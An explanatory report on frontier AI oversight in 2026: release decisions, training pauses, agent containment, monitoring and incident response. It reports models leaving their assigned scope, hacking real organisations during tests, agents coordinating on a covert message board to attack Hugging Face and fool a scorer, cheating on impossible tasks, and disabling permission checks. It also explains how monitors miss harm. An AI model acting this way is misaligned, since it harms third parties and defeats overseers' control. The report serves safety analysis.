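On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. Astra then got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Material from that test might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer the browser was running on.

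On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. The company required safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, and it concluded that those in place were sufficient for release. Two days later it began to make Astra available, but reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Defenders were to get them next, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests that included attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI added filters and monitoring because Astra did not refuse the remaining 8.5 per cent.

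Restrictions can hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through another company's software stops.

OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the safeguards. AISI had also tested Astra and found that it sometimes left its assigned scope, a finding included in the system card published at launch. The Critical threshold concerns what a model can do, so it doesn't set a rate of such behaviour that would block a release. The higher rate from AISI's supply-chain simulation became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after customers began using Astra.

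### Two pauses and a shelved release

By then OpenAI had stopped training twice. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, when new security and safety requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold after that.

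The second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access in September. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not have known that training had resumed.

Before restarting, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses its agents had found and improved how it monitors and shuts down runs. It also cut training off from the live internet and gave agents a stored copy of web pages to practise on. The company says its tests found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from the monitors. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs to the flaws they had reported. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*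 notes that OpenAI will reconnect its models once safeguards have improved enough, without saying what would count as enough. Outsiders can judge a pause more easily if the company publishes its conditions for ending the pause when it begins, because they can then compare those conditions with what the company did.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had overstepped its scope in internal tests and had been planned for release in October. In November the company cited it as an example of a model it holds back when more time is needed to meet its safety standards. This is better evidence than either pause that OpenAI's process can result in a decision not to proceed, since the company gave up a planned product over the model's behaviour before any customer had used it. OpenAI has complained that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so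 that caution does not leave a developer behind its rivals.

### Anthropic drops a promise and later delays a model

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

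Anthropic's reason was that a careful developer that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses the chance to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the policy, warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

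Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its rivals would continue. But Anthropic may seldom have the significant lead that would oblige it to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If each developer relaxes its rules because another has, the thresholds stop working when competition makes them most necessary.

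Both companies have since paused voluntarily, so Transformer's headline was premature. In November Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

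The delay shows that a developer in a close race can hold back a model even when no rule requires it to. But nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted the delay from the policy, and nobody can rely on Anthropic to delay again. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi observes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing to its own disadvantage. He also considers the standard it sets for the industry far too low.

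### Employees get the model first

A company usually uses a new model internally before releasing it. Internal use can be riskier than an ordinary release because employees may give the model access to source code, credentials and computing power that no customer could offer. It also often begins before anyone outside the company has examined the model.

OpenAI had to repair its safeguards after a model that worked on long tasks took misaligned actions inside the company. It replayed some of the sessions with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of those actions. OpenAI judged all the actions that the monitoring still missed to be low in severity. The replay was a sensible condition for using the model again, but employees had discovered the problem by using the model. For Astra, OpenAI required an alignment test before wider internal use. OpenAI designed the test and decides what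 counts as a pass.

Legal duties are more limited when a company uses a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An official who asks only about release may therefore miss months in which the company was already using the model.

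### Who can enforce the decision

Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These bodies can act quickly and see everything, but they belong to the organisation whose product they would hold back.

In September, Amodei proposed that developers give outsiders, whom he called *embedded evaluators*, continuing, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The pilot review by METR and Redwood found flaws in the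 company's internal monitoring that outsiders could not have found by testing only the finished model. Evaluators can report such flaws but cannot order a training run to stop.

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An Illinois law goes further by requiring annual audits of frontier developers, though only from 2028. Developers now release a new model every few months, so an annual audit will mostly examine decisions they have already carried out. It can still affect later decisions if the auditor publishes its findings.

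The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including extra duties for the most capable ones. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

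| Who | Power over the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can stop training or release at once | Can change its own rules, and loses money by stopping |
| Embedded evaluators | Can inspect training and report what they find | Cannot stop anything, and depend on the company for access |
| White House accord | Asks for internal controls and an outside auditor | Voluntary and unenforceable |
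| Illinois audits | Compulsory every year from 2028 | Mostly look back at decisions already made |
| European Commission | Can fine a developer or have a model withdrawn | Withdrawal comes after a model has reached the market |

Of these, only the developer can stop a dangerous training run directly. The two companies disagree about whether a government should be able to do so. Amodei wants developers to assess the risks before training or internal use. Government agencies or licensed testers would then test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they found the risk unacceptable. But OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for US law would make evaluation of the most capable models compulsory without letting the government's testing centre approve or block them, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει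 διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the international standards OpenAI proposed in September were also not meant as a licensing system or a compulsory check before release.

Giving a regulator the power to block a model would close the gap before release, but the regulator could use that power well only if its tests were ready when the model was and its staff could find the weak point in a safety case within weeks. AISI is among the best-equipped public testers, yet the hardened cyber range it built soon became too easy for new models. A regulator with less expertise would probably either delay safe models or approve whatever the developer submitted.

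## Limiting and monitoring what a system does

A model's operator, the party that runs it, may be the developer, a company that tests the model, or a customer such as the plumbing wholesaler. A customer usually cannot retrain the model, but any operator can decide which files, accounts and networks an agent can reach, and can monitor what the agent does there.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It advises operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes. A forgotten permission is therefore dangerous even if no outside attacker would have noticed it.

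### The first restrictions and what they cost

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access that its current task requires. The wholesaler's agent needs to read the accounts and send email to chase unpaid invoices, but it does not need to cancel invoices. If it needs permission to issue a refund, it should lose that permission once the refund is done. This causes delays, because the agent stops whenever it needs access that nobody foresaw, and an employee must then decide whether to allow it. Busy employees avoid these delays by granting broad access at the start. Casper and Mindermann cite a warning from Huawei's cloud business to customers not to "grant permissions with a single click to save time".

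An isolated environment, or sandbox, has to restrict access to both files and network connections, since an agent with free use of one may be able to get around the limits on the other. However, a sandboxed agent cannot see live data. It can write a repair for a wholesaler's accounting software, but somebody else has to test the repair on the real accounts. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend single-use environments where possible. These leave nothing behind for the next agent to misuse, but each new task has to start from scratch.

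Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent into other systems. If they expire after an hour, a stolen or forgotten one soon becomes useless, but a job that runs overnight loses access partway through. The operator can prevent this by renewing them automatically, though this brings back much of the risk that the time limit removed.

The strictest practical rule for network access is an *allowlist*, a list of the only addresses an agent may contact, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has had network access off by default. An allowlist suits an agent that works with one supplier's website, but open-ended research requires pages that nobody can list in advance. The operator of a research agent therefore has to accept either worse research or more exposure.

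Irreversible actions should require human approval. Singapore's guidance for agents also recommends approval for high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has marked as off limits. Waiting for approval causes delays, and Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have both told US officials that users who see many requests begin to approve them without reading them, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Operators therefore benefit more from sending few enough requests that someone reads them. Anthropic's data on its own agents are a little more encouraging, since experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

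Finally, the operator must be able to interrupt the agent by a means the agent cannot alter, and must test that it works. In January 2026, an Anthropic model accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end the session, but the command failed because of a configuration mistake. The model tried to give up seven more times, then looked for other ways to finish the task and broke into a third party's systems. The session ended only when it reached its limit on computing use. Testing the command would have taken minutes. Stopping an agent halfway can leave half the invoices changed, so the operator also needs a way to undo the work.

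An operator can relax these limits as an agent builds up a good record. But good behaviour with few permissions is only weak evidence of how the agent will behave with more.

### Which safeguards rest on mature practice

The 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles. The last column gives a rough ranking, which Casper and Mindermann's account supports, although they do not grade the principles individually.

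| Principle | What it requires | State of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the access the current task needs | Mature |
| Traceable identity | A way to tell which agent acted, and for whom | Fairly mature, except for short-lived agents |
| Auditability | Records from which others can reconstruct what happened | Fairly mature within one organisation |
| Validated deployment | Tests that match the freedom the agent will have | Developing |
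| Adversarial resilience | Resistance to attacks on the agent and its tools | Developing |
| Multi-agent stability | Limits on how faults spread between agents | Immature |
| Runtime assurance | Checks that the agent still behaves as it did when approved | Developing |
| Interruptibility | Means to pause, redirect, stop and reverse | Stopping is more mature than reversing |
| Legibility | Explanations of the agent's decisions that people can follow | Widely required, but methods are weak |
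| Human oversight | Human decisions at set points | Common in products, but strained by volume |

The mature practices mostly come from ordinary computer security, where companies have long had to limit what employees and programs can do. Work on multi-agent stability has no such history to draw on. Several agents can each pass their own tests and still cause harm together, for example when one agent makes a mistake and the next follows it as an instruction.

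The companion report relies heavily on what developers publish about their own practices, so it is better evidence of what companies agree on than of how much harm those practices prevent. It covers agents that malfunction or that someone has hijacked or misused, but not an agent that works as built and effectively pursues the wrong goal. A cap on refunds would still limit the damage from such an agent, but an explanation written by the agent may not help much.

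Responsibility is also divided. The developer of an agent builds the controls, the company that deploys it configures them, and a cloud provider often supplies the isolated machines. Each can reasonably believe that another has fixed a weakness in the controls.

### Anthropic's tests were not isolated

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of hacking skill, which the security company Irregular had built for Anthropic. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing.

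Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It suspended all its cyber tests the same day and had found the three cases by the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the organisations did not know about the activity until Anthropic contacted them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The most serious case exposed several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, the model's actions affected 15 outside systems.

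Most of the safeguards depended on the belief that the test environment was isolated, which nobody had checked, so several were weakened at once when it proved false. Anthropic had switched off the filters that protect its public models to measure the models' full skill, which is safe only in a sealed environment. The instructions set no limits on where the models could search, and the false statement that they had no internet access made them more likely to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

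Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It partly withdrew that judgement in September, after a second search found the January incident. It now says that the models also interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that they were reckless. When researchers replayed the run by Claude Mythos 5 and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked.

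Clear instructions would also have helped. When another model, Claude Opus 4.7, replayed the run, it acted against the real company about 69 per cent of the time. The rate fell to about 23 per cent when the researchers added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, and to zero with a forceful note from the operator. Like AISI's results for Astra, these results support stating the limits but not relying on them alone. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck as saying that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". He recommends blocking outgoing connections by default and recording every attempt. An operator can check such a block from inside the test machine before each run.

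### What monitors see and miss

Limits on a system never remove every route to harm, so the operator also has to monitor it. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that monitoring can catch some unwanted behaviour but has "substantial limitations". How limited it is depends on what the operator monitors. After its incidents, Anthropic tested which of its monitors would have caught them, which allows an unusually direct comparison between monitors.

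*Inputs* are the instructions and documents a system receives. A filter on inputs can stop a dangerous request before the system acts on it. Anthropic's cyber filters would have stopped all three of the original incidents almost immediately, because the instructions described an attack exercise. But they would also stop nearly every legitimate test of hacking skill for the same reason, so Anthropic does not use them in those tests. Input filters also miss harm that nobody asked for, because a system can cause harm while following a harmless-looking instruction such as "Reduce the total of unpaid invoices."

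*Outputs* are the text, code or images that a system returns. A monitor can catch bank details in a reply, but it may miss a harmful result that the system delivers in harmless-looking pieces. A system with tools may also do damage before it writes its reply.

Monitoring *actions* covers each use of a tool, such as opening a file or making a payment. Anthropic's filter for its coding agent checks most proposed actions before they happen. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of those by the third, an internal research model. The filter's instructions allowed ordinary exercises, and that model's run looked much like one. The same action can be acceptable in one context and harmful in another, and a monitor may be unable to tell which context applies.

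*Internal states* are the patterns of numbers inside a model as it computes. In principle, they could reveal things the model does not write down. But researchers can interpret only part of them, and Anthropic says its analysis of Mythos 5 only "weakly suggested" a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. Customers who use a closed model over the internet cannot examine these states.

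*Host and network* records show which programs ran on a machine and what it connected to. They do not depend on anything the model writes, and security teams have used them for decades. In Anthropic's tests, they could have shown that supposedly isolated machines were reaching the internet. They are much less useful for detecting harm done through a permitted channel, because a wrongful refund in the accounting software produces the same network traffic as a proper one.

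A system's *written reasoning* can be the most informative thing to monitor and also the most misleading. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews records after the event, would have caught the research model's incident, but probably only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. Mythos 5, however, repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning. The monitor accepted this and flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

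An operator can therefore run one monitor with access to the model's reasoning and another without it, and investigate when either raises an alarm. This would have helped with both models, but it produces more false alarms.

### One million actions a day

False alarms limit how much monitoring an organisation can use. Suppose an operator's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would catch 9 harmful actions a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

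- Harmful actions found: 10 × 0.9 = 9, with 1 missed.
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.
- Time to review them all at five minutes each: 1,009 × 5 = 5,045 minutes, or about 84 hours.

Reviewing the alarms would take ten or eleven people working full days, seven days a week, and only about 1 alarm in 112 would be real. The monitor correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of harmless actions, but there are so many of these that false alarms far outnumber real ones. The reviewers also risk the same fatigue as people who approve requests all day.

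Raising the monitor's catch rate to 99 per cent would find about one more harmful action a day but barely change the reviewers' workload. Lowering the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags to 0.01 per cent would cut the review to about 9 hours. In practice, though, a monitor that flags fewer actions usually misses more harmful ones.

The operator could add a second check before a person sees an alarm. If this check dismissed 95 per cent of the false alarms and 10 per cent of the real ones, about 58 alarms would remain, or 5 hours of work. The number of harmful actions missed each day would rise from 1 to about 2. This may be acceptable when the harm is minor, such as a wrongly sent email, but hardly when it is serious, such as a deleted backup.

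The monitor could also block the actions it flags instead of raising alarms. This would prevent harm, but it would stop about 1,000 legitimate actions a day. A reasonable compromise is to block flagged actions only when they are irreversible and to review the rest afterwards.

The example treats each action separately, but a harmful run usually contains many. If a monitor had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each of ten harmful actions, it would miss all ten only about once in a thousand runs. But the chances are often not independent; with Mythos 5, the same argument repeatedly misled the monitor.

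An operator cannot tell from a monitor's alarms what share of harmful actions it catches, because the alarms don't show how many it missed. To estimate that share, the operator has to plant known examples of harmful actions and count how many the monitor flags. The estimate holds only for harmful actions that resemble those examples.

Monitoring only a sample of actions makes detection far less likely. According to a commentary on Anthropic's safety reporting, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the cyber incidents all took place in a part of the company's activity that it sampled at a rate of only 0.2 per cent. At that rate, the monitor in the example would find one harmful action about every eight weeks.

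### Why training against a monitor can backfire

A developer whose monitor keeps finding bad behaviour may want to train the model with a penalty for each alarm. The model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor does not notice, so training rewards both.

Suppose a model commits 100 violations a month and the monitor catches 90. After training, the monitor catches 9. The model may now commit only 10 violations, of which the monitor still catches 90 per cent, or it may commit 90, of which the monitor catches 10 per cent. The developer sees 9 alarms in either case, so the alarms are no longer a fair guide to the model's behaviour.

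Written reasoning is especially vulnerable to this, which is why OpenAI's guidelines call for hiding it from automated graders. Anthropic has sometimes failed to hide it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for several such mistakes and argues that they give a misleading picture of how well aligned current models are ("CoT", or chain of thought, is another name for written reasoning). An investigator may conclude from the reasoning that a harmful act was an accident when the model intended it.

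A developer can still fix a known fault by repairing the training tasks that reward it, and can check whether the improvement is real by keeping at least one monitor or test out of training. Anthropic's newer models did better on a test of biased reasoning that the company had kept out of training. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, so the models are unlikely to have simply learned to pass such a test.

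### AI systems that oversee AI systems

No human team can read everything that agents do. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. Reading those at five minutes each would take a person more than 750,000 hours, so Claude read them instead. It found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

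The result is useful, but a Claude model was judging the records of Claude models. If the models share a blind spot, the reviewer will miss the cases that matter most. Anthropic's first search also relied on an AI agent and missed the set of records that contained the January incident. People discovered the omission only because they were assembling records for METR.

An AI reviewer may also be less capable than the system it oversees. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account of a simulated world was based on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A more capable reviewer might have done better, but the developer would then have to know whether it could trust that reviewer. Adding a third system to watch the second raises the same question about the third, and it helps only if the third fails in different ways from the second.

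The operator can make such failures less alike by using models from different developers, although even these may share weaknesses. It can also withhold the agent's explanation from one of the reviewers and set simple fixed rules for the most dangerous acts. A rule that no agent may delete backups, for example, does not depend on anyone's interpretation. People should also read a random sample of the records that the AI reviewer passed as harmless, because reading only the records it flagged would not show them what it missed. Casper and Mindermann add that monitoring must run independently of the agent, so that the agent's report is not the only record of what it did.

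### Monitoring beyond one operator

The wholesaler's bank cannot read the wholesaler's logs, so when an agent requests a payment, the bank needs another way to know which agent is asking, on whose behalf and with what authority. *Agent identity* provides this information through unique identifiers and credentials that the agent cannot pass on. If the agent logs in with a clerk's password instead, the bank's records will attribute the payment to the clerk.

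Parts of a system for identifying agents already exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, so websites can check that the requests came from it. China's internet regulator has called for a central register that would show who developed an agent and what it can do. But many agents exist for only a few minutes, which makes a lasting identity impractical. A signature also doesn't show that a request is harmless, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model privately can leave it out. Identity is therefore most useful if banks and other services give unidentified agents less access. That would put some honest developers at a disadvantage, and whoever ran a compulsory register could gain considerable power over which agents may operate.

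Users and outsiders notice problems that monitors miss, as when a customer receives a wrong invoice. An operator can show users a list of what an agent did for them, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel for outsiders to report problems. These measures can only supplement the operator's own monitoring, since two of the organisations in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing.

Cloud companies can see their machines and network traffic, and they can isolate a machine when its user has lost control of what is running on it. They are well placed to notice unexplained use of computing power, which may matter if an agent has copied a model or started running one without permission. They usually know much less about what the machines are being used for. Google has proposed running agents on hardware that keeps data encrypted even during processing. This protects customers but may leave the cloud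 company with less to monitor.

Developers can also fail to monitor how their own staff use AI. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Colleagues found out only when they noticed the damage. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a log.

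Gaps in monitoring may become more dangerous as models improve. Redwood Research warns that a more capable model could learn which small part of its activity is unmonitored and exploit that gap. A company should therefore know what share of its internal model use it monitors, and an outside evaluator should ask for that figure.

### Should a kill switch be compulsory?

A *kill switch* stops an AI system immediately. Official texts already call for similar measures. Once its duties for high-risk systems take effect, the EU AI Act will require that people can interrupt these systems with a "stop" button. A Chinese framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations. Singapore's guidance on one type of agent recommends placing the switch on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with.

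An off switch limits the damage whether the cause is misalignment, a hijacked agent or an ordinary fault, and operators can use it before they know which. A legal requirement to have one would also reach companies that would otherwise save the money and leave their customers or neighbours to bear the harm. To comply, a company has to find out where its agents are running and which credentials they hold, and decide who may stop them. Otherwise, it may not realise until an emergency that it doesn't know these things.

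Stopping a system can itself cause harm. A hospital that relies on an agent to schedule operations needs a way to schedule them by hand if the agent is stopped, and a payment system that stops halfway may lose track of who has paid. This is a reason to give operators several degrees of intervention. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework starts by slowing an agent's use of tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and reserves complete shutdown for critical cases. Operators are also likely to act sooner if they can pause one agent instead of shutting down everything.

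Someone could also misuse the switch. If one switch controlled the agents of thousands of companies, an attacker who gained control of it could stop them all, and an official could use it against a company for political reasons. This is a serious argument against a single national switch, but a much weaker one against requiring each operator to be able to stop its own agents.

A kill switch also does nothing until somebody sees a reason to use it. Anthropic's test runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and nobody stopped them because nobody knew there was a reason to. A switch can't recall open weights or restore deleted data either. Casper and Mindermann warn that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or get around a shutdown. If it has copied itself to machines that nobody can identify, the operator's switch can't stop those copies. Requiring a kill switch could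 therefore create false confidence, particularly if a company treats it as a substitute for monitoring.

On balance, a requirement to be able to stop agents makes sense for operators whose agents can move money, change critical systems or reach the open internet. Small companies that use an agent to draft letters could rely on the provider's own stop function. The law should specify a testable result, because having a stop button doesn't show that it works. For example, the law might require that a named person on duty be able to halt every agent and cancel its credentials within five minutes, from a system the agents cannot reach. Regular drills would show whether this works, and an inspector could ask to watch one.

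## Responding when a system acts outside its instructions

Once someone has halted an agent, its operator still has to find out what it did, close the route it used, decide when to restart it, and tell anyone it harmed. Guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 sets out ten practices for this work in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. OpenAI was testing agents of this kind when they broke into Hugging Face in July. The guidance did not exist yet, but the published reports on the attack are detailed enough to show where it would have helped and where it might not have.

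### Control incidents and near misses

The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits their operator set. These limits may define the task or keep people in charge of it, and they may be implicit. A *near miss* is an event that creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one.

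Four events at the plumbing wholesaler show where the lines fall:

- The agent cancels forty unpaid invoices to lower the total. This is a control incident, even if nobody had thought to forbid it.
- The agent tries to cancel them and the accounts software refuses. This is a near miss.
- A fraudster hides an instruction in an emailed invoice, and the agent obeys it and sends him money. This is a cyberattack. The agencies count an action as instructed if an adversary directed it.
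- The agent breaks into a customer's computers to find out when the customer will pay. This is a control incident at the wholesaler and a cybersecurity incident at the customer.

The source of a control incident is an AI system that the operator can switch off and whose records it can read. Victims of cyberattacks rarely have this advantage. However, other copies of the same model may be doing the same thing elsewhere. A control incident also need not involve a breach of computer security. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without permission.

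The definition can be hard to apply in the first hours, when nobody knows whether a person directed the agent. The word "significant" also lets an operator decide that an embarrassing event does not count, and the agencies have left a common scale of severity for later work. The guidance is voluntary, but a law firm writing in the National Law Review expects the two definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, and the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care.

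### From a message board to Hugging Face

The attack began during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses on its public products, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, with some from GPT-5.6 Sol. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

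| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service. The notes grow into a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team sees both the messages and some of the internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
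| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. Responders find that agents had taken administrator-level control, and take the service offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and build a new message board. |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its customers. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
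| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected. |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals agents attacking the company's own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two cases, tells Hugging Face and begins containment. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |
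| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR publishes an independent one. |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and alerted law enforcement before it knew the source. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents had run their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They started with access to one machine and gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, most of them overnight on a weekend.

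METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best account of the agents' behaviour. It found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work in turn. Agents joined even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

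METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Early reports, including Fortune (2026) in July, had said they were looking in Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they had already found a way to produce the required answers by cheating. They expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

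The two explanations call for different fixes. If the agents had wanted answers, OpenAI could have reduced the temptation by keeping answers off the internet. If METR is right, the bigger problem was the tasks themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Letting agents report a task as impossible without penalty would remove much of the reason to cheat.

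METR's independence had limits. Two of its employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to AI models, and it acknowledges that it knew it needed to keep companies willing to invite investigators. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where the report notes it. The bigger limitation is that the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings or whether its planned repairs would work.

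### Who could have stopped the test

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop before its agents reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The internet access in May was at least a near miss, and probably a control incident, under the agencies' later definitions.

On 27 June the security tool worked, and responders correctly concluded that agents in a test were using an internal service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff then decided that the test could continue. For the *prepare* stage, the agencies recommend a written policy for responding to defined events, with automatic enforcement where possible and severity scores agreed in advance. A rule that unauthorised contact between agents stops the run would have spared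 the on-call staff a judgement they were badly placed to make, because stopping the run themselves meant interrupting an important test over something that had not yet hurt anyone.

By 5 July the company had more evidence but had not connected it. A team had seen the message board in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July compromise did not know of the board or understand its significance. They treated the compromise as a break-in to one service and repaired that service. A shared register of near misses might have helped staff connect the two events, if the team in May had thought its discovery worth recording. The agencies also recommend drills, which are an easy way to test whether such a report reaches the person who can stop a run.

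One recommendation is to start or resume a run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. This leaves the decision to people who can accept a delay. On 5 July, however, the rule would have helped only if someone had told those leaders about the message board.

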